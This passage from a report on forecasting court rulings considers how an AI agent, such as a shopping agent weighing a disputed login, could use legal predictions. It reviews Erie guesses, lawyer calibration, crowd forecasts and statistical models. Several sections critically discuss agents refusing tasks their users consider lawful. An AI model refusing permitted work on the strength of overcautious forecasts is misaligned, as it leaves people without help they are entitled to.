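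Dworkin would say that one side already had the better legal claim before any court ruled. On Hart's theory, existing law may not have settled the question, and the court may have had to choose. The American legal theorist Lawrence Solum calls law "underdeterminate" when it excludes some results but leaves more than one available. Endicott illustrates the limits by pointing out that no common-law court could make the companies' directors work as Mrs Sorenson's servants, but some courts have the power to award a new kind of damages.

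Dworkin objected to courts creating a liability and applying it to past conduct, because he thought the state should use force against people only under standards that already existed. Endicott replies that retroactive rulings are not always arbitrary. The companies already had a duty to take care and broke it, so they can hardly complain if a court stops them from escaping the consequences through the way they sold the drug. It would be different if the state already ran a scheme to compensate patients, or if the ruling made good manufacturers pay for the mistakes of bad ones.

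The meaning of a forecast depends on who is right. Suppose the shopping agent predicts a 30% chance that a court would find the login unlawful. If the question already has a legal answer, the 30% measures uncertainty about that answer, and better legal research might reduce it. If existing law doesn't settle the question, the 30% is the chance that a judge will choose to rule the login unlawful. After a certain point, the agent could then improve its forecast only by learning more about the judges.

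It is hard to tell from past rulings which situation the agent is in. Endicott observes that judges who write "we hold that the defendant is liable" rarely specify whether the defendant was already liable or the court is imposing a new liability. They may not have decided which they mean. He proposes asking which of the court's reasons the legal system's institutions had already committed the court to act on. Answering that question takes legal judgment about each opinion, and Endicott thinks judges can do their work well without answering it. A model trained on their opinions therefore learns from an unlabeled mix of old and new law.

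The distinction makes little practical difference to the customer, since the ruling will apply to her past login either way. It matters more to a developer who wants the agent to respect other people's existing rights. If the law gave no answer at the time of the login, the shop had no settled right to exclude the agent. The agent might still have good reason to hold back, for example to avoid deciding a dispute in its own user's favour, but it couldn't justify doing so by the shop's existing legal right.

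### A guide for acting under uncertainty

O'Keefe and colleagues avoid much of this debate because they propose prediction as a guide to action, not as a theory of law. If a legal question already has a right answer, a court that hears both sides will probably find it more often than the agent would alone, so the expected ruling is evidence of what the law is. If the question has no answer yet, the ruling will supply one and apply it to what the agent did. Either way, the agent has reason to consider the expected ruling, and it doesn't need to know whether Hart or Dworkin was right.

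Hart accepted something close to treating law as a prediction of rulings where the law is unclear. He wrote in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that at such points individuals "can only predict how courts will decide and adjust their behaviour accordingly". He added that a guarded prediction is often the only useful answer to a question about what the law is.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that courts are more likely than the agent to find the right answer. An accurate forecast of rulings by South Carolina's highest court in 1960 would have been a poor guide to the rights of the students in *Bouie*, who sat in at a segregated restaurant. O'Keefe and colleagues exclude bribery and other corruption from the forecast, but an honest judge can still share the prejudices of the place and time. How well a forecast reflects people's rights therefore depends on the courts it predicts.

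This approach is also in some tension with the aims of law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse illegal acts even where nobody can sue. Holmes's bad man would have no reason to refuse there. Their agent is closer to the "puzzled man", whom Hart thought the prediction theory had neglected and who is willing to do what the law requires once he is told what that is. They want an agent that treats law as a reason, as people with Hart's internal point of view do. In unclear cases, however, the method they find most appealing has the agent predict courts' rulings from the outside, as the bad man does.

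Hart's account shows how an agent could accept that it must not act illegally and also use forecasts to find out what that involves. He compares many legal predictions to predicting that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally. The prediction is reliable because players accept the rule, so a forecaster relies on other people's internal point of view. The agent would be like a person who accepts a duty to arrive on time and checks the traffic to meet it.

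The puzzled man and the bad man ask different questions about the same forecast. If both learn that there is a 30% chance that the login is unlawful, the bad man multiplies 30% by the likely damages and compares the result with the value of the shoes. The puzzled man wants to know whether he may take a 30% risk of wronging the shop. A more accurate predictor would not settle that, because the question is how much risk he may impose on someone else.

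### Room for argument

Other objections concern what happens to the law when many people rely on forecasts. Hildebrandt, in *Law, Prediction and Uncertainty*, distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. The odds in a dice game stay the same, but judges and litigants anticipate the consequences of what they do, so past rulings may be a poor guide to future ones. She also expects people to game predictive systems. For example, a shop might copy phrases into its terms because a model associates them with past victories.

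Hildebrandt is mainly concerned with what she calls contestability. The central concepts of law have more than one defensible meaning, which she considers a strength. Each side can argue for its reading, and a court eventually closes the dispute. These rulings develop the law, and new cases come to differ from those in the records. Hildebrandt thinks a constitutional democracy should want this gap between training data and new cases, though engineers usually regard it as a problem. She therefore warns that high accuracy "could stifle the development of the law".

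This danger comes from people who treat a forecast as settling the question, such as a judge who defers to it or a litigant who gives up because of it. Accuracy alone would not create the danger, because a perfect predictor would forecast a court's change of mind. Holmes wanted lawyers to make more precise predictions, but he also thought that a slight change in public attitudes could reopen much of the law.

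Whatever the shopping agent predicts, the shop can still sue and try to persuade a court. The customer is worse off. If her agent refuses a login she thinks is legal, she may have nobody to persuade, because the agent bases its estimate on past cases and may not respond to her reasons. The harm is small in this example, since she can log in and buy the shoes herself. It would be greater if she depended on an agent to deal with a bank or a government office.

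Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), argues that even a perfect forecast would lack something essential to a judgment. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle and can work out which ink marks a court's printer will produce, and a "syntax monster" that predicts the same document from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Each reproduces, word for word, what a human judge would have written. Suppose the document orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. He wants to know what justifies the order, but the Martian can only tell him about particles, and the monster only about patterns of words. A human judge whose only explanation was that she had missed lunch would also fail to answer him.

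Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes that AI systems shouldn't act as judges, even if nobody could distinguish their decisions from human ones. One reply is that the monster's document contains the same legal reasons as the judge's would have, so Tom's lawyer can check whether those reasons are sound. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that the monster did not base its decision on them.

How much this matters depends on what the system is doing. A court can force Tom to pay, so whoever makes the decision owes him a justification. A customer whose agent warns her about a legal risk is more like the client of a cautious lawyer, and an accurate warning may be all she needs. But if the agent logs in despite the shop's written refusal, the shop can reasonably ask what gave the agent the right, and replying that the shop would probably lose in court doesn't answer that question.

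### Cases that never reach a court

People sometimes change the law by breaking it, or by doing what the authorities believe is illegal. An agent that relied on forecasts of South Carolina's courts would have advised the students in *Bouie* to leave, but sit-ins like theirs helped bring about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited racial segregation in restaurants.

The best answer is that requiring AI to follow the law restricts software and leaves people free to protest. Civil disobedience has moral force partly because the protesters act on their own convictions and risk punishment, while an AI agent does neither. This answer becomes less convincing as people rely on agents for more of what they do. Software that organisers need to book buses, print leaflets and raise money might refuse to help with a sit-in.

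Prediction could also slow legal change in ordinary lawsuits. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026), which presents a model for forecasting the US Supreme Court, argues that prediction helps people follow the law and gives parties who can foresee the result more reason to settle. But courts also need opportunities to reconsider their earlier decisions. A claim that would probably fail under current law is especially likely to settle before a court hears it, and it may be the claim that would have persuaded the court to change the law. If Mrs Sorenson's lawyers had relied on a forecast based on the established rule about proof, they might have advised her to accept a small payment.

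AI agents could remove such cases at an earlier stage, since an agent that holds back creates no dispute to settle. But agents would still do things they expected courts to allow, and people who objected could still sue. The missing cases would therefore mostly be challenges to restrictions that courts had already upheld. If an early ruling favoured the shoe shops, law-following agents might all stop logging in, and no later court would have a reason to reconsider the ruling.

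Stiglitz replies that courts control much of the information predictors use. Courts can choose when to disclose which judges will hear a case and whether to name the author of an opinion. If forecasts became too influential, courts could release less information. But this would also make it harder for people, and for an agent that wanted to obey the law, to find out what the law requires.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest the more direct remedy of letting agents take some actions that may be unlawful. Legislatures can also change a rule without waiting for a lawsuit, and Stiglitz thinks forecasts could help them find areas of law that are hard to predict and may need clearer rules. He is mostly concerned about the future, because he expects the drawbacks of accurate prediction to get worse as the technology improves and spreads to the lower courts.

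### A judge that answers in advance

*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2025) describes an imagined legal system in which citizens can know in advance how the court will rule. In 2030 a new democracy appoints a language model called Judge.AI as its only judge. Human legislators write the statutes, and Judge.AI applies them without case law or lawyers. Before acting, a citizen can describe what she wants to do, and the model will tell her whether it is legal and why. If she goes ahead and the state prosecutes her, Judge.AI will give the same answer.

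Kieffaber directs his argument at textualists, who believe judges should follow the words of a statute rather than their own views of what would be good. He argues that their only fundamental reason for this is that people should be able to predict how the law applies to them. He thinks a consistent textualist therefore has to welcome Judge.AI, because it would make the law more predictable than any existing court does, and that anyone who objects must care about something other than predictability.

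He asks readers to assume that Judge.AI interprets words with perfect accuracy. But if words have open texture, even a perfectly accurate reading of "without authorization" might not determine whether the shopping agent may log in. Judge.AI would then have to choose an answer, and would be making law for the whole country in response to one person's question.

Hart's warning about settling unforeseen cases "in the dark" applies less to Judge.AI than to an ordinary statute, because the citizen describes a particular situation, but she describes only her side of it. The customer would mention her account and the permission she gave the agent. In court, the shop could explain that automated visits overload its servers or help people commit fraud. With Judge.AI, the model might settle the question before the shop knew anyone had asked it.

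Kieffaber could reply that a fixed answer is often more valuable than the best answer. Hart gives the example of driving, where it matters much more that everyone uses the same side of the road than which side it is. Access to online shops may be partly like this, since shops and customers could plan around either rule. Mrs Sorenson's case is different, because a firm answer known in advance would help the drug companies plan but would do little for her if the answer were that she gets nothing.

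Even if Judge.AI would be a good judge, that gives only limited support to forecasting how human judges will rule. Kieffaber counts a legal system as predictable only if people can deduce its results from written law. Rule by a despot who always decides in his own interest doesn't qualify, however easy he is to anticipate, because he can change his mind. Holmes, by contrast, thought it worth looking for patterns even in a whimsical emperor's decisions. The shopping agent has to work as Holmes described, by inferring what judges will do from what they have done before. Unlike Judge.AI, those judges are not committed to ruling as predicted.

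## How well judges, lawyers and crowds predict courts

US federal judges often hear disputes governed by state law, typically because the two sides come from different states. When the state's highest court has not settled a legal question, the judges have to predict how it would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues compare an agent's forecasts to these predictions, known as *Erie* guesses. Later state rulings give some idea of how accurate the guesses are.

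### How a federal judge makes the guess

The name comes from *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). A train had severed Tompkins's arm while he was trespassing, and under Pennsylvania's judge-made law the railroad owed him nothing unless it had injured him wilfully or wantonly. He sued in federal court, where judges applied a more generous common law of their own. The Supreme Court ended that practice and required federal courts to apply state law, including law made by state courts. Otherwise people could change the law that governed them by changing courts. A Kentucky taxi company, for example, had dissolved and re-formed in Tennessee so that a federal court would uphold a monopoly that Kentucky courts considered illegal.

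*An Erie Silence* (Shaull, 2019) describes what a judge may use when state law is unsettled. The main source is the opinions of the state's highest court on related questions, including remarks not needed to decide the case. The judge should also follow a lower state appeals court unless other evidence shows that the highest court would disagree. The judge may also consult treatises, the law of other states and, in the words of one federal appeals court, "any other reliable data".

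In November 2016 Ricardo and Marisol Soto crashed into a trailer that had overturned on a Minnesota interstate when the truck driver swerved to avoid deer. They sued the trucking company, partly for choosing its driver carelessly, a kind of claim that Minnesota's highest court had never expressly recognised. The federal judge applied the test that the Minnesota court itself uses for proposed new claims. He asked whether the claim grows naturally out of an established right, whether other states recognise it, whether it would conflict with other laws and, if so, whether the extra protection for injured people is worth the conflict. He concluded that the Minnesota court would accept the claim.

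To answer the fourth question, the judge has to decide what the law should be, even though the task is supposed to be predicting someone else's answer. Glassman, in *Making State Law in Federal Court*, argues that federal judges can't avoid this. *Erie* requires them to apply state law but doesn't require them to predict what a state court would decide. He compares the state's past opinions to data points and its law to the function that connects them. Where no binding federal precedent has settled which function to use, the judge has to choose one, and Glassman thinks it should be the one that gives the best result. If he is right, federal and state judges may agree more because they have similar views about good law than because federal judges are skilled at forecasting. An AI agent that copied the federal judges' method would also rely partly on its own legal judgment, which O'Keefe and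 colleagues hoped prediction would avoid.

Federal judges may even predict that a state court will overrule itself. In 1957 a federal appeals court predicted that Mississippi's highest court would abandon a rule from 1928, and the state court did so nine years later. In the meantime, federal courts applied a rule that Mississippi had not adopted, and someone who relied on the prediction in a Mississippi state court in 1958 could have lost. So even a correct prediction of what a court will eventually hold can be a bad guide to what it would hold today.

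Some critics think federal judges should stop guessing how state courts would rule. In *WLF Urges Supreme Court to Rein in Federal Courts’ “Erie Guessing”* (2025), the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, objected to two appeals decisions that had imposed new duties on Uber, one after the murder of a driver and the other after an assault by a man impersonating one. It argued that federal courts must apply state law as the state's highest court has declared it, without predicting what that court might add. This rule is easier to apply than a forecast, but it favours whoever benefits from the absence of a ruling. An AI agent that followed it would treat a login as permitted until a court had prohibited it.

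### One hundred guesses

Shaull studied how states respond to *Erie* guesses by taking a random sample of 100 from the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering seven states from North Dakota to Arkansas, and the ten trial courts below it. He followed each guess using databases that track citations between cases. State courts later agreed with 23 of the guesses, states rejected 5, and the highest state courts never cited the other 72.

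Shaull concludes that the guesses work well because the states contradicted only 5% of them, but this counts every guess that got no response as a success. The states agreed with 23 of the 28 guesses they responded to, or 82%. According to his lists of cases, seven of those agreements came from lower state courts and one of the rejections from a legislature. The highest courts, whose decisions the judges were trying to predict, agreed in 16 of 20 cases. That is a respectable record for unsettled questions, but with only 20 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 90%.

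The silent cases are hard to score because a state's highest court can answer a question only if someone brings it a suitable case, which it can usually decline to hear. Shaull interprets silence as acquiescence, partly because more than half of the unanswered guesses were at least fifteen years old. He also notes that state courts had often discussed the same areas of law in the meantime. In 2005, for example, the Eighth Circuit predicted that Iowa's highest court would let a man who had fallen from a stepladder ask the jury to infer the manufacturer's negligence from the accident itself, without proving that he was not at fault. The Iowa court has since ruled on the same doctrine at least three times without mentioning the prediction. It may have had no objection, or those cases may have raised different points. Shaull's method could also miss a state ruling that contradicted a federal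 guess without citing it.

Even agreement is imperfect evidence of forecasting skill, because state judges can read the federal opinion before they rule. In 1999 a federal court in Minnesota predicted that the state would allow a lawsuit over the disclosure of a private fact only if the fact was disclosed to the public at large, or to so many people that it was practically certain to become public. Four years later, Minnesota's highest court adopted the same standard and relied on the federal decision in applying it. The court ruled against 204 workers whose employer had sent their Social Security numbers to 16 managers. The federal judge may have predicted the result, helped to cause it, or both.

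One of the rejected guesses concerned the ordinary word "damages" in an insurance policy. In 1988 the full Eighth Circuit held that the word's plain meaning covered compensation for legal claims but excluded other court-ordered payments, such as the cost of cleaning up pollution. In 1997 Missouri's highest court held that this reading misconstrued Missouri law. Experienced judges had thought the word's meaning was clear, and an agent that decides for itself which cases are clear could make the same mistake.

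### Living with a wrong guess

A wrong prediction can permanently deprive someone of their property. Gerda DeWeerth's Monet disappeared from Germany at the end of the Second World War, and decades later she traced it to a buyer in New York. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, predicted in 1987 that New York's highest court would require an owner to have searched diligently for a stolen work. It found that DeWeerth had not searched hard enough and ruled for the buyer. In 1991, in a case about another artwork, New York's highest court rejected this rule because it would encourage trade in stolen art. DeWeerth asked the Second Circuit to reopen her case. The court acknowledged its mistake but refused in 1994, because it thought lawsuits have to end at some point.

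The federal appeals judge Gregg Costa later began an opinion about another attempt to reopen a case by writing that "*Erie* guesses are just that—guesses." A judge at least hears both sides before guessing, whereas an AI agent, like Judge.AI, would normally hear only one.

### Asking the state court

Instead of guessing, federal judges can send the legal question to the state's highest court and wait for an answer, a procedure called certification. Florida's legislature authorised the procedure in 1945, but nobody used it until after the US Supreme Court praised it in 1960. By 2024, 49 states and the District of Columbia had some version. The question must usually be one that could decide the case, and the state must have no controlling precedent on it.

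Certification replaces a forecast with a ruling, but it is slow and the state court can refuse to answer. According to Shaull, studies have found an average delay of about fifteen months. Several large states accept questions only from appeals courts, and Missouri's highest court has held that it has no jurisdiction to answer certified questions. In *Avoiding Rejection*, Breland examines Ohio, Nevada and Alabama, the states that most often declined over the previous two decades. Their courts sometimes declined because a new precedent had already answered the question, because another issue might make an answer unnecessary, or because they thought they had too few facts to answer well. No state requires its court to give reasons for refusing.

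Breland's main example is a federal lawsuit in Tennessee, *Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life Insurance Co.* A jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate for a loss. A Tennessee statute capped such awards and would have reduced hers to $700,000. She argued that the cap violated the state's constitution, and no Tennessee precedent settled the point. The federal trial court certified the question to the Tennessee Supreme Court, which declined to answer after seven months but suggested that the federal appeals court could ask again.

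Without asking again, the appeals court predicted in December 2018, by two votes to one, that Tennessee's highest court would find the cap unconstitutional, and it refused to apply the cap. In 2020, in *McClay v. Airport Management Services*, the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld a different cap, on compensation for harms such as pain and suffering. In a footnote, it called the appeals court's *Lindenberg* decision "unpersuasive" and noted that the decision was not binding.

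The footnote suggests that the federal judges had guessed wrong, but it was not a ruling on the punitive damages cap. When Breland wrote in early 2024, state courts in Tennessee were still applying the cap and federal courts were not, so the same $3 million verdict could be worth $3 million in federal court and $700,000 in state court. A lawyer predicting what a plaintiff would collect had to know which court would hear the case, and an AI agent that asks only what "a court" would decide leaves that out.

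### Lawyers and their own cases

A federal judge predicting a state court's ruling may write that the court "would hold" for the plaintiff whether the judge is 55% or 95% sure. Federal judges' record therefore provides some evidence of their accuracy but none of their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. An agent that decides whether to act based on a predicted probability needs both accuracy and calibration.

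Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues tested lawyers' calibration in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010). They asked 481 American lawyers, each with a case set for trial, to state the minimum result they hoped to achieve and their chance of achieving it. After the cases ended, the researchers compared these forecasts with the outcomes. The lawyers got exactly their minimum in 32% of cases, did better in 24% and fell short in 44%. Overall they were overconfident, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. Women were slightly better calibrated than men.

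The researchers also tried to improve the lawyers' calibration by asking some of them to think of reasons why they might not reach their goal, but this did not help. A developer could similarly try to make an agent more cautious by having it list the arguments against its user before giving a probability. The lawyers' results are a reason to test that step before relying on it.

This study measured more than lawyers' ability to predict the law. Even when every legal question is settled, a lawyer can fall short because a witness performs badly, a client decides to settle, or a jury awards less than expected. The researchers did not separate these causes, so nobody can tell from the results how well the lawyers would have predicted rulings on a disputed legal term alone. The lawyers were also predicting their own success. They might have been less optimistic about a stranger's case, with no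 client to encourage and no work of their own to defend. The shopping agent is more like the lawyers in the study, because a favourable forecast lets it complete its task.

### Experts against a simple model

A contest during the US Supreme Court's 2002–03 term avoided some of these problems. Ruger, Kim, Martin and Quinn recruited 83 legal experts, mostly academics, and asked them to predict cases in their own fields before the justices heard argument. The experts could read whatever they liked. The competing statistical model used only six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from, what kind of party had brought the appeal, and whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative. None of the six covered the wording of the statute or the quality of the arguments. For example, if the lower court's ruling was liberal, the model predicted that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor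 would vote to reverse.

The model predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly and the experts 59%. Surden (2011) cites these figures in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* as evidence that constitutional cases are notoriously hard to predict. The Court usually reverses about two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so someone who always predicted reversal would typically have done better than the experts.

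However, the experts and the model were about equally good at predicting individual votes, with each getting roughly two-thirds right. Although the experts knew far more law, the model did better on the justices in the middle, who often decided close cases. A similar number of correct vote predictions therefore gave the model more correct outcomes.

This contest comes closer than the lawyers' study to testing predictions about unsettled law, because the Supreme Court mostly takes questions on which lower courts or lawyers disagree. The answers also arrive within months, so nobody has to interpret cases that never got one. But the results, including the experts' 59%, come from a small group of exceptionally difficult disputes and can't be extended to all legal questions. Surden points out that how predictable the law is varies greatly by context. A driver who stays below the speed limit can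 be fairly confident of obeying it, and software handles ordinary tax returns well enough for the tax authorities to accept them routinely.

The model also benefited from an unusually stable court. The same nine justices had sat together since 1994, so the researchers could fit the model to hundreds of the justices' earlier votes. An agent considering the shoe-shop login would not know which trial judge might hear the case, and that judge might never have ruled on a similar one.

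### A crowd of forecasters

Combining many people's forecasts can cancel out some of their individual mistakes. Since 2009, the law professor Josh Blackman has run FantasySCOTUS, an online game in which players predict how each justice will vote. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analyzes more than 600,000 predictions from the game, made by over 7,000 players. It tests over 275,000 ways of forming a crowd, such as counting only the players with the best records so far or giving those players more weight. The best version correctly predicted 80.8% of case outcomes.

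That is well above the 59% the experts managed in 2002, but the comparison favours the crowd. Its players could change their predictions until the Court ruled, so they could take account of the justices' questions at oral argument, while the experts had to commit earlier. The cases were also different, and 80.8% is the best result from a very large number of simulated crowds. Each crowd used only information available before the decision, but someone choosing a method in advance would not have known which would do best. Many of the other crowds also beat the strategy of always predicting reversal, so the crowd's advantage does not depend entirely on selecting the best result afterwards.

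A crowd like this needs a steady supply of similar questions that are answered promptly, because players' past records help show whose predictions deserve more weight. The Supreme Court provides this, hearing a few dozen cases a term. The press covers them closely, and lawyers publish detailed arguments on each side. A dispute over an automated login in a local trial court would attract far fewer informed forecasters, and if the two sides settled, there would be no ruling to check their predictions against.

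## Statistical forecasts made from court records

A crowd can forecast only the cases that enough people follow, but a statistical model trained on a large set of court records can give a probability for an obscure dispute as quickly as for a famous one. That is closer to what the shopping agent needs. Two studies from 2026 tested such models, one on US Supreme Court cases and the other on ordinary US civil lawsuits.

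### How a trained forecaster works

To build a forecaster, a researcher collects past cases and describes each one by a set of inputs. These can be a handful of facts, like the six that Ruger's group used for the Supreme Court in 2002, or the full text of the documents. Each case also has a label for its outcome. A training program adjusts the model until it can predict the labels from the inputs, and the researcher then tests it on cases it was not trained on.

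The test cases should be later than the training cases, because the model will be used to predict future rulings. Stiglitz points out that cases from the same year share conditions such as the public mood or relations among the judges. If a researcher shuffles the cases and trains on a random half, the model can learn facts about a year that nobody could have known before that year began.

The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right. It means little without a baseline, such as the accuracy of always predicting that the Supreme Court will reverse.

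Accuracy and calibration don't always go together. Suppose courts decide 100 disputes over automated logins and find 70 of the logins lawful. A forecaster that gives every login a 70% chance of being lawful is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish lawful logins from unlawful ones. A second forecaster is 99% confident in each prediction and gets 85 right. It is more accurate but badly calibrated, and an agent that relied on it would be wrong 15 times when it expected to be wrong once.

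Researchers use two scores to measure this. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second about 0.15. The second does better despite its false confidence because the Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster tells cases apart. The expected calibration error measures only calibration. To compute it, researchers group forecasts by stated probability, find the gap between that probability and how often the predictions in each group came true, and average the gaps. The first forecaster's error is zero and the second's is 0.14.

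### Text written after the decision

In 2016 Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues used the text of cases to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a rights violation. A year later Katz, Bommarito and Blackman published a model covering nearly two centuries of the US Supreme Court. It used data from earlier terms to predict later ones, and got about 72% of justices' votes and 70% of case outcomes right. Over the past century it beat a simple guessing rule by nearly 5%, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced by Best Practice AI, a website of AI case studies.

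Both models used information that nobody has before the ruling. One input to the Supreme Court model was the timing of the Court's decision, which can be a clue to the outcome because a divided court may take longer. The European study had a bigger problem because its text came from the court's own published judgments.

A judge writes a judgment after deciding who wins. If she has ruled against the customer in the shoe-shop case, her summary of the facts may dwell on the shop's written warning and leave out an email in which the shop encouraged customers to try software assistants. A model trained on such summaries can infer the result from what the judge chose to mention. Machine-learning researchers use the term "leakage" when a model's inputs contain information about the answer in this way.

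Medvedeva and Mcbride, in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% really predict court decisions. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, cite that survey and object that many models learn from material that was unavailable until the court ruled, including the judgment and its findings of fact. One way to avoid this is to use documents from the start of a case. Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022), in *ClassActionPrediction*, used plaintiffs' complaints to build a dataset of US class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. They present it as a harder test than earlier ones.

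Leakage also makes some striking results hard to interpret. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The French Civil Code lists factors a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes, but doesn't rank them, so the standard leaves judges a great deal of freedom. Models trained on a single judge's rulings consistently did better than a model trained on many judges' rulings. The best single-judge model had an F1 score of 93%, compared with 83% for the many-judge model. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Zambrano concludes that outcomes depend on the judge. This may well be right, but the data came from the rulings themselves, so a single-judge model could also have learned how that judge describes a parent who is about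 to win.

When an agent uses a predictor to assess its own plans, no judge's summary is available, so the agent has to write the description itself, usually of something it has been asked to do. A model trained on tidy judicial summaries may predict much less accurately from that description.

### One term of the Supreme Court

Stiglitz took more care over timing than most. He collected about a thousand Supreme Court decisions, with about nine thousand individual votes, from the terms beginning in 2010 to 2024. For each case, he used language models to turn the lower court's decision, both sides' briefs and the oral argument transcript into a structured summary. The summary covered the legal stakes and how often and how sympathetically each justice questioned each side. He then further trained Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, to estimate the probability that each justice would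 vote to reverse. To predict the outcome, he simulated each case 10,000 times, accounting for the justices' tendency to vote together, and counted how often a majority voted to reverse.

He kept the entire 2024 term out of the training data and used it as the test. Hints of the outcomes could still have slipped into the summaries if the language models that prepared them had been trained on news of the 2024 decisions.

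Stiglitz also refitted the older methods and ran them on the same term:

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Method of Ruger's group | 68% | 72% |
| Method of Katz's group | 68% | 75% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 81% | 76% |

The 82% comes from a term with only 56 cases. Stiglitz's model got 46 right, and always predicting reversal would have got 41. His figures imply that the whole difference comes from nine cases in which the model predicted that the Court would uphold the lower court. It was right about seven and wrong about two. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Stiglitz acknowledges that the sample is small and has been publishing predictions for the following term as a further test.

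The model tended to predict reversal when it had no strong signal either way. The Court unanimously upheld the lower court six times that term, and the model predicted only one of these decisions correctly. One of the five it missed was *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the justices upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

The model also made a mistake in a case about the meaning of a statute. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man had been convicted of making false statements to a federal banking agency, and the Court held that the law did not cover statements that were misleading but not false. The model expected Justices Alito and Thomas to uphold the conviction, but both voted to reverse. Stiglitz thinks the model may have given too much weight to their usual scepticism towards criminal defendants and too little to their commitment to the words of a statute. A lawyer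 who read the statute and ignored the justices' reputations might have made a better prediction.

The model was fairly well calibrated. Its expected calibration error for votes was 0.058, so its probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average. Its Brier score for votes was 0.17, which Stiglitz compares with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time, a score that is easy to beat. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal, roughly the overall rate, would score about 0.23. For whole cases, the model scored 0.16 and the equivalent forecaster would score 0.20. The model's probabilities were therefore informative, but less so than Stiglitz's comparison suggests. Stiglitz also reports that the model was right about every case in which it was at least 75% confident. A well-calibrated forecaster should get a few of those wrong, so the model was either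 lucky or too cautious.

### Differences between areas of law

Some subjects were much harder to predict than others. The model correctly predicted six of ten criminal procedure cases, twelve of sixteen on economic activity, eleven of twelve on the powers of courts and all eight on civil rights. Stiglitz suggests that the unpredictable areas may be those where Hart's open texture is greatest and existing law does not settle the answer.

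He also gives two explanations that his data can't rule out. The model may be worse at some subjects, as language models are worse at programming languages that few people write about online. Or the litigants may behave differently. A defendant facing prison will pursue an argument that a company would drop, so criminal cases may reach the Court on weaker legal arguments. With ten cases in a group, the difference could also be due to chance.

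Controversial cases can be easy to predict. The model correctly predicted 90% of the decisions announced in June, when the Court tends to release its most contested ones, compared with 67% of those from March to May. It also did well on cases that divided the justices six to three, where many of the votes followed familiar ideological lines. In these cases, competent lawyers may disagree sharply about what the law requires but still agree about who will win. Such a case is unclear by this report's definition, but an agent could forecast it with confidence. The forecast would rely on the current justices' views, so it could change when one of them retired.

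### What oral argument adds

At oral argument the justices question each side's lawyer in public, usually months before they rule. Chief Justice Roberts once looked at 28 cases and found that the side facing more questions lost 86% of the time. Nielson (2026) writes in *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court* that most observers correctly predicted almost every case in the 2025 term, "especially after oral argument".

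To measure the questions' effect, Stiglitz trained a second version of his model without them. Its accuracy on cases was 71%, down from 82% and slightly below the 73% achieved by always predicting reversal. It still predicted individual votes better than that rule, by 70% to 65%. The questions helped most in identifying cases in which the Court would uphold the lower court. Without them, the model found only three of the fifteen. The model predicted Justice Gorsuch's votes barely better than chance until it had the transcripts, but they made almost no difference for Justices Alito and Thomas.

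Someone deciding whether to act never has this information. When the shopping agent considers logging in, no judge has asked questions about it. The agent also lacks the lower court's decision and the briefs, which even the weaker version of the model used. If the dispute reached the Supreme Court, a forecaster could match the 82% figure only years after the agent had bought the customer's shoes.

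### A hundred thousand ordinary lawsuits

Few disputes reach the Supreme Court. Lera and colleagues examined 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts across twelve US states. The records contained 835,190 filings and court orders. The plaintiff won 22% of the cases and lost 44%, and the record showed a settlement in the other 34%.

The model makes a new forecast every time someone files a document, using only what was on the record by then. Lera and colleagues trained it on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the latest 20%. They removed the document that recorded the result and everything else filed on or after its date, so the leakage that spoils many other studies should be much less of a problem here.

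A language model first answers a fixed set of questions about each document, such as who the parties are and what they want, and writes a short summary. The system then converts the text into a list of numbers, with similar documents getting similar numbers. It uses these to find the earlier cases that most resemble the current one and calculates how often the plaintiffs won them. The five inputs with the most influence on the forecasts were all win rates of this kind. Lera and colleagues compare this with a lawyer's reasoning by analogy, but a lawyer looks for cases that are alike in the respects that matter legally. Two disputes about online accounts may have almost identical records, except that in one the owner sent a letter refusing access, and that letter may decide the case.

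The model picked the right outcome for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. These percentages count documents, so a case with fifty filings affects them more than a case with five. When the model gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of losing, it was right 95% of the time. Only one document in twenty received a probability above 90% for either of these outcomes. For predictions in the middle of the probability range, the model was right about half the time.

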